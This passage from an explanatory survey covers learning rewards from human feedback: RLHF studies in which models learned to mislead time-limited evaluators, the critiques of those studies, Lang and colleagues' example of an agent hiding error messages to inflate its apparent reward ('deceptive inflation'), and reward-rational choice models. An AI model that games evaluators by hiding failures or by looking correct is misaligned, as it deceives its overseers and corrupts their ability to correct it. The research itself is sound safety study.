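Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so more errors do not explain its rise. Nor does less effort by the evaluators, since those on the reading task used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Users who approved of GPT-4o's flattery could see what they were rewarding, but these evaluators were looking for correct answers and missed the errors.

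When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages short before giving them to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not assess whether an answer was right because they did not receive the passage at all.

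Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences case with full passages, a newer model and a requirement to argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two cases or repeat the human evaluations.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long articles, and that truncating inputs is common when computing power is limited. On this reading, the experiment shows what can happen when feedback contains almost no information about correctness. It is still poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, because a developer would normally let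 the policy read the passage it is questioned about.

The programming result is more convincing. The code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result's main limitation is that only ten students judged the programs, and the increase in their error rates barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

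### People judging newer models

That experiment used models from 2023, and later studies have tested how people judge the output of more capable ones. Wen and colleagues did not instruct the model in their main experiment to argue for a wrong answer. The two 2026 studies described next assigned positions to the models, so they measure how well people resist a false argument but not how often people encounter one.

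In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between the two assistants. Annotators usually aren't told the correct answer either, because developers ask for their judgement when there is no correct answer to show them.

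An opposing argument can help people judge claims they cannot check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading arguments by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

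The length of an answer also affects how often people catch errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants had an estimated 25% chance of rejecting a wrong answer if it was short, 54% if it was medium and 31% if it was long. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Short answers may contain little to check, and long ones more than people manage to check, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm either explanation.

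### Feedback from a partial record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a developer can learn from people who see only part of what a model does. Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the annotator reads a log. Here y stands for everything the agent does, and O(y) for the log. The annotator fills the gaps with a belief B(y′ | o), the probability that the agent did y′ given that the log shows o. If r is the reward that the annotator would assign with full knowledge, the reward they appear to assign is

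r_obs(y) = Σ B(y′ | O(y)) · r(y′)

where the sum runs over everything the agent might have done. Lang and colleagues assume that annotators choose between logs as in the Bradley-Terry model, using these averages as scores. If each course of action always produces the same log, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons learns r_obs up to a constant. The policy then learns to do what looks best in the log. The same holds for DPO.

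Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the agent can try it normally, try it with error messages hidden, or skip it. The rewards below are invented.

| What happens | True reward | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | 6 | Success |
| It fails with errors shown | −4 | Errors |
| It fails with errors hidden | −5 | Nothing |
| The agent skips it | 0 | Nothing |

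If the log shows nothing, the annotator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation. They therefore value an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. Trying normally has a true average reward of 1, and the annotator's estimate is the same. Hiding errors has a true average of 0.5, but the annotator estimates it at (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, so training selects it. An annotator who put the chance of a hidden failure above 80% would prevent this, because an empty log would then look worse to them than visible errors.

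Lang and colleagues prove that such mistakes take two forms. Take a policy that is best according to r_obs but not according to r, and compare it with a policy that is truly best but does not maximise r_obs. The first policy must show at least one of these:

- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate its results by more on average, and its apparent reward is higher.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate its results by less on average, but its true reward is lower.

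Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" here refers to the effect on people's beliefs, whether or not the model intends it. In the paper's example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so annotators suspect that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce a long log to prove that it did the work, although the annotators would rather not read it.

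### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knows exactly what annotators believe can try to work backwards from the apparent rewards to the true ones. Unlimited comparisons reveal the differences between the apparent rewards of all possible logs. After fixing the constant, each log gives one equation for the true rewards. For the empty log, it is

0.8 · r(skipped) + 0.2 · r(hidden failure) = −1

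Rewards of 0 and −5 satisfy this equation, but so do −2.5 and 5. The second pair would make a hidden failure almost as good as a success. The annotator would give the same feedback under either pair, so no learning method could distinguish the two pairs without a further assumption.

A second equation can resolve the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues assume that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the states the agent passes through, so the same event may count toward several totals. Suppose another log explicitly records that the agent skipped an installation, and the comparisons imply that skipping is worth 0. If skipping is worth the same in both cases, the first equation gives −1/0.2 = −5 for a hidden failure.

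Let d be a change to the true rewards that, like the rewards themselves, is a sum over states. If d averages to zero under the annotator's belief for every possible log, adding d does not change the feedback. By the general theorem, the true reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the only such change is d = 0. In the paper's notation, this condition is ker **B** ∩ im Γ = {0}, where **B** is the table of beliefs and Γ turns rewards for single states into totals.

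The developer must therefore know both what annotators saw and what they believe about the part they didn't see. If the developer in the example wrongly assumes that annotators put the chance of a hidden failure at 50%, the same equation gives a reward of −2, and training again selects hiding errors, as it does for any assumed chance above 25%. An assumed chance of 22% gives about −4.5, which is wrong but still leads to the right policy. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is recoverable, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

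Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small cases with simulated annotators. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and training that accounted for the annotators' beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback left the reward ambiguous. Real people's beliefs are harder to obtain, because they differ from person to person and nobody holds a probability for every possible course of events. The researchers suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that affect the reward, such as whether the installation worked.

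### Widening what annotators observe

Developers can respond more directly by enlarging O(y). In the programming example, adding a test with negative numbers would distinguish the two programs, and an experienced programmer might find the error without running anything. More time helps too. Groups of three to five people without a time limit produced the correct answers in QuALITY, so people can answer the questions that Wen and colleagues' evaluators could not answer correctly in three minutes.

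Developers can also use models to point out faults in an output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes report faults that do not exist. It also cites tests in four games, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

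Extra information does not always improve judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right and let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be correct may look for support and find it, so extra information can reinforce their mistake when the answer is wrong.

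*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that the form of the help matters. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate, with different kinds of help from a fact-checking model. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker's verdicts were right on 60.5% of these. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations.

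This gain of four percentage points came from sentences where the fact-checker's verdict, which these raters did not see, was correct. Accuracy on those sentences rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On the other sentences, accuracy was 64.0%, not reliably different from the 61.5% without help. Other raters, who saw both the verdict and the model's reasoning, did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. This offset the benefit on other sentences, so showing the verdict and reasoning brought no significant gain across all 280 sentences.

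The gain also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues could detect this because they had reliable labels from high-quality raters. A developer would have no such labels for outputs that nobody can check, and could not easily tell whether the help made annotators more accurate or only more likely to agree with the model.

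## Feedback as a choice among options

A feedback function gives the value an annotator returns, but it doesn't explain why. A developer needs some explanation to infer what the annotator wants. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one for comparisons, and Lang and colleagues adapted it to annotators who see only part of what a model does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a single explanation for many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume people tend to pick options that lead to higher reward.

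Their examples come from robotics, where people judge a course of action, such as a path across a room. The output y is the equivalent for a language model.

### Choice set, grounding and β

The choice set C contains the options an annotator is assumed to have chosen from. In a comparison, the annotator sees all of them. In other cases, the set is implicit. For example, someone who guides a robot arm along a path is assumed to have chosen that path from all those they could have shown.

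The grounding function ψ maps each option to a behaviour, or to a probability distribution over behaviours. This is necessary because only behaviours have rewards, and an option may be something else, such as a button or a sentence. In a comparison, each option is already a behaviour, so ψ leaves it unchanged.

The rationality coefficient β determines how reliably the annotator picks the option with the higher reward. The chance of choosing option c is

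P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. If an option can lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. For two outputs A and B, it becomes

P(A | r, {A, B}) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

which is the Bradley-Terry model when β is 1. Here β plays the same part as the trust values of Hosseini and colleagues, with 0 for random choices and negative values for someone who tends to pick the worse option.

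Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form for a developer who knows only how far an annotator's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many probability distributions fit that average, and the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no further assumptions. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. If the two options are worth 2 and 1, a β of 1 means an average shortfall of 0.27, and a β of 5 means a shortfall of 0.007.

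### What one choice reveals

A learner can use Bayes' rule to infer a reward function from an annotator's choice. The probability of a reward function after the choice is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice under that function. If the learner considers two reward functions equally likely and the annotator chooses A over B, the function under which that choice was more likely becomes the more probable of the two.

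| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A if β = 1 | Chance of choosing A if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 0.007 |

If β is 1, the probability of the first function rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.73

If β is 5, the same choice raises it to 0.993. An annotator with a β of 1 would have to choose A five times in a row to justify that much confidence. In the limit of infinite β, each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

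Ordinary reward model training uses the same probabilities but keeps only the reward function that best fits the choices. Keeping a probability for every possible reward function shows how uncertain the learner still is, but it usually takes too much computation.

### Approval, sentences and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations, rather than its absolute performance. They therefore treat a thumbs up as choosing what the robot did and a thumbs down as choosing what the person expected it to do. The chance of a thumbs up is then σ(β · (r(actual) − r(expected))), where the expected behaviour plays a role similar to KTO's reference point.

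With a β of 1, a reply worth 3 gets a thumbs up 73% of the time from users who expected a reply worth 2, but 27% of the time from users who expected one worth 4. If an assistant improves and its users' expectations rise by the same amount, its approval rate does not change. A developer who assumed that expectations were fixed would wrongly conclude that the assistant had not improved.

When the feedback is a sentence, the options are the other sentences the person could have used. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moves would obey the literal instruction, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have told it to do that.

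The formula can reproduce this reasoning. Suppose the person wants the robot either to stay still or to walk round the water. The behaviour they want has a reward of 2, and any other behaviour has a reward of 0. "Do not go into the water" allows both behaviours, so its average reward is 1 whichever one they want. "Stay still" has a reward of 2 if they want stillness and 0 if they don't. If these are the only two sentences available and β is 1, someone who wants the robot to walk round the water chooses "Do not go into the water" 73% of the time, and someone who wants stillness chooses it 27% of the time. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for the two wishes and hears this instruction therefore assigns a 73% probability to the person wanting the robot to walk round the water.

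This conclusion depends on the assumed alternatives. If the choice set also includes "Walk round the water", the person had an equally precise sentence for each wish and used neither. The instruction about the water is then 24% likely under both wishes, so the learner's estimate stays at 50%.

Switching a robot off is informative because the person could have done nothing and let it carry on. Jeon and colleagues treat "off" as choosing the path so far and then standing still, and doing nothing as choosing the path the robot was about to complete. Suppose completing the path is worth −2 if a puddle on it is harmful and 2 if it is harmless, and standing still is worth 0. With a β of 1, pressing the switch raises the probability that the puddle is harmful from 50% to 88%.

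Not pressing it is informative too, because it raises the probability that the puddle is harmless to 88% if the person was watching. If they watched only half the time, the figure falls to 63%. The same problem arises when people using a chat assistant don't click to give feedback.

### Choosing which kind of feedback to give

When someone can either correct a robot's path or switch it off, their choice between the two kinds of feedback is also informative. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with the same formula. Here the options are the kinds of feedback, each grounded in the behaviour it would lead to. A separate coefficient, β₀, describes how well people choose among them.

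One test of the idea used a simulated person and a robot crossing a grid that contained lava. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so the person's best response was to switch the robot off. A learner that considered the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the decision to switch off. In another layout, correcting the path was best, and the learner could infer from the unused switch that reaching the goal mattered. Considering the person's choice of feedback type (the meta-choice) gave no advantage when the person made that choice at random (β₀ = 0), but the advantage grew as β₀ rose.

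A system can also use the formula to choose which kind of feedback to request, by estimating how much each kind would change its beliefs. In other grid experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling finer details. Those experiments used strict constraints, so the simulated people never made mistakes.

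### Six kinds of feedback from simulated annotators

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six involve making simulated bodies move, three involve driving, and one has a robot arm sweep an object into place. Each environment has a true reward, and the researchers computed most of the feedback directly from it. For demonstrations and corrections, they used policies already trained on that reward.

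| Kind of feedback | What the simulated annotator returns |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch performed by an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point |
| Description | A reward value for a cluster of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

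They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and then a policy on each reward model. Without noise, some kinds produced policies as good as the experts in three environments. In others, such as a swimming task, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage.

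Descriptions succeeded partly because the feedback was simulated. The learner received 10,000 descriptions, each giving the average true reward of a small group of similar steps. Few people could assign a numerical value to a particular combination of joint angles and movements, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect.

They then added random errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. In the two environments they examine most closely, ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. Demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between nearly equal attempts.

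A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. Policies for a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward, while policies for an ant-like body performed poorly despite a high correlation. A distorted reward can therefore rank the behaviours a policy encounters well enough to train it, and a small distortion can greatly harm performance if it affects behaviour that training reinforces.

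Averaging the predictions of all six reward models matched the best individual model in one environment and did no better than the average individual model in another. Averaging must combine models that differ in scale and uncertainty, and it gives an unreliable model the same weight as the others unless the developer weights them differently.

### Combining feedback through likelihoods

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid averaging by learning one reward function from four kinds of feedback at once. For each kind, they specify a likelihood, the probability of the observed feedback given a reward function. If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities:

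P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) · P(comparisons | r) · P(demonstrations | r) · P(ratings | r) · P(stops | r)

In the earlier example, choosing A over B multiplied the odds of the first reward function by 2.7. If a stop multiplied them by 7.4, the two together would raise that function's probability from 0.5 to 0.95. The likelihoods determine how many comparisons a stop is worth, so the developer does not have to decide.

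Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with a coefficient β. A demonstration counts as a series of choices, one action at a time, and the demonstrator favours actions that allow a higher total reward from that point on.

Ratings need a different formula, because a score is hard to ground in behaviour. In the 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues ground every possible score in the behaviour being rated. All scores then have the same reward, so the choice formula would make them equally likely, and ratings would provide no information about the reward. In practice, they train on ratings by minimising squared error, outside the choice model. Baur and colleagues instead assume that the annotator perceives the reward with some noise and reports which of several intervals it falls in. If the reward is 1.5 and the boundaries are at 0 and 2, the chances of a low, middle and high grade are 18%,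 44% and 38%. The method learns the boundaries from the data, so the steps between grades need not be equal.

In one model of stops, the chance that a person intervenes rises with how far the behaviour so far has fallen short of the best available actions. In Jeon and colleagues' off-switch model, the person instead compares standing still with what the robot is about to do. If someone presses a button to stop the robot, this is evidence against its past actions under the first model, but against its upcoming actions under the second.

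Listing every reward function is impossible in all but the smallest problems, so Baur and colleagues train a neural network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the network so that the observed feedback is probable under rewards drawn from these distributions. On small grids, their method took about 5 seconds, while a standard method that samples from the exact distribution took about 155.

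Policies were scored on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Combining all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best result in four of six environments. The combination scored 100 on a grid with a cliff, where averaging separately trained reward models scored 54.9. In a spacecraft-landing task, however, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the combination scored 93.5.

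The combined method also received more feedback in total, since each kind had its own allowance. When the researchers fixed the total, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the three control tasks. On the grids, using the whole allowance on one informative kind was often better.

### Scope compared with nine dimensions

Reward-rational choice covers some evidence that falls outside the definition of feedback by Fernandes and colleagues, which requires at least one model output. If a robot finds shoes neatly lined up at the entrance, it can infer that someone prefers them that way, since people could have left them anywhere. The model has produced no output in this case.

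The 2024 framework by Metz and colleagues is wider still, but it classifies feedback without giving it probabilities. Three of its nine dimensions describe the person:

- whether they mean to evaluate, instruct, describe or none of these
- whether they express the feedback explicitly
- whether they volunteer it or answer a request

Three more describe whether the feedback is about one behaviour or several, a particular case or a general feature, and something the person observed or only imagined. The last three are the length of the behaviour judged, the number of values available and whether other sources of reward exist.

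The choice model can represent many of these differences. For example, a demonstration concerns imagined behaviour, and pressing an off switch is volunteered feedback. The model has more difficulty with a remark such as "My eyesight is bad, so I might confuse small objects." This remark contains no information about which behaviour is better, but it should change how a learner treats the same person's other feedback. In the 2024 framework, it is information about context. A learner using the choice model could lower that person's β for judgements about small objects, but the formula does not specify how to calculate the new β from the remark.

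Metz and colleagues add that a volunteered thumbs up or thumbs down may signal an unusually good or bad reply, so it should count differently from a rating that the system requested.

### When the choice set is wrong

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit choice set is risky because nobody observes it. In the earlier example, suppose the learner assumes that the annotator chose A over B, but B never occurred to the annotator, who was choosing between A and a third output worth 0 under both reward functions. With a β of 1, choosing A is 88% likely under the first function and 73% likely under the second. The probability of the first function should therefore rise to 0.55, but the learner raises it to 0.73. After ten such choices, the learner's estimate is 0.99995, when the evidence supports only 0.87.

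Jeon and colleagues measured a related error in their lava experiment, where the learner misjudged how well a simulated person chose between corrections and the off switch. When the person chose at random but the learner assumed they had chosen carefully, its beliefs moved far from what the evidence supported, and the behaviour it inferred was much worse. Misjudging the person's level of care did little damage if they chose with at least some care. The researchers conclude that a learner should ignore which type of feedback people chose if they seem to make that choice badly.

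Even with the right choice set, the formula can be impractical to compute. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours requires summing over all of them. The ideal summaries that annotators wrote in the Reddit experiments had up to 48 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible texts of 48 tokens. Brown, Ek and Mullins also object that a single choice cannot express a ranking, a set of equally good options or a demonstration of what to avoid.

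Their alternative turns feedback into partial orderings, which rank some behaviours above others and leave other pairs unranked. The learner treats each behaviour as a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it, much as in the Plackett-Luce model. A good demonstration ranks above everything the policy has done so far, and a bad one ranks below. The sets contain only behaviours the learner has already seen, so the sums over them have few terms. Brown and colleagues report that this clearly outperformed the standard approach of training on demonstrations and then comparisons, again with simulated feedback.

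This keeps the idea of choice but changes the options. Metz and colleagues made another substitution in their 2025 experiments, comparing each demonstration with random behaviour because this worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. Neither set of options realistically describes what a person considers while demonstrating. Researchers selected them because they make training work, so the resulting β is little evidence of how carefully the demonstrators chose.

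### When β is wrong

A wrong β matters less when all the feedback is of one kind and comes from one annotator, because only the product of β and the reward affects the choices. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. A wrong β causes problems when a developer combines sources with different values of β and assumes the values are equal.

Suppose output A is 1 point better than B, and C is 1.5 points better than B. Careful annotators with a β of 2 compare A with B and choose A 88% of the time. Hurried annotators with a β of 0.5 compare C with B and choose C 68% of the time. A developer who assumes β is 1 for everyone infers that A is 2 points better than B and C is only 0.75 points better. The reward model then ranks A above C, although C is better.

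The same thing can happen with two kinds of feedback from one person, who may compare paths well but steer a robot arm badly. A developer could use a separate coefficient β for each annotator, each kind of feedback, or each combination of the two. Brown and colleagues recommend sharing β only between feedback of the same kind from the same source.

Baur and colleagues tested how much such mistakes hurt performance. They made simulated annotators' comparisons and demonstrations noisier than the learner assumed, added errors to ratings, and changed how readily annotators stopped the agent. The table shows how much of its original performance each method kept on two grids.

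| Feedback that the learner misjudged | Performance kept with that kind alone | Performance kept with all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 25–79% | at least 90% |
| Ratings | 51–72% | at least 90% |
| Stops | 22–35% | at least 90% |
| Demonstrations | 10–19% | 38–50% |
| All four | – | 43–50% |

Other feedback therefore made up for most errors in comparisons, ratings and stops, but not for bad demonstrations. One reason may be that each learner had only one demonstration on these grids, compared with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. If that demonstration follows an unlucky path, there are no others to offset it, and a learner that models the demonstrator as reliable gives it a lot of weight. The averages come from ten runs and are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 17 points.

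Baur and colleagues add that a developer need not set these coefficients in advance, because the learner can infer them along with the reward if it starts from plausible assumptions about people. Doubling β has the same effect on the predicted choices as doubling the reward, so this works only if something else fixes the reward's scale, such as a range of plausible values for β.

### Errors that have a direction

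In the choice formula, mistakes become less likely as the difference in reward grows, and they are not biased towards any particular feature of the options. However, many of the errors people make come from such biases, such as choosing an answer because it is long or agrees with the user.

If the first reward function is correct, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. But if B is longer and annotators add 2 points for its length, they choose B 73% of the time when β is 1. A learner that does not account for this bonus grows more confident in the second reward function with more data, and is practically certain of it after 100 choices. If the annotators are unbiased and the learner's only error is to assume a β of 5 instead of 1, it is overconfident after a single choice. It still settles on the correct function as choices accumulate, because the annotators choose A 73% of the time.

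A developer who knows about a bias can include it in the model of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues suggest modelling people who weigh the robot's reward against their own effort, since someone may switch a robot off only because correcting it is tiring. For answer length, the developer could add a bonus for longer answers when predicting the annotator's choices and leave it out of the reward used for training. The developer cannot tell from the choices alone whether people wrongly favour long answers or really want them, and so needs other evidence, such as judgements from experts who have time to check the content.

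The maximum-entropy argument doesn't remove this difficulty. It supports using the exponential formula when a developer knows only how far choices fall short on average, but a developer who has seen annotators favour longer outputs knows more. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism will not suit every kind of feedback, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

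The experiments with several kinds of feedback cannot show how often this happens, because their simulated annotators start from the true reward and mostly make random errors. Metz and colleagues name real human feedback as the next step, as do Baur and colleagues. Combining kinds of feedback might also help with biases if the biases differ between kinds. For example, a person who prefers long answers in comparisons may still write short demonstrations. But if the same bias affects every kind, multiplying the likelihoods makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward.
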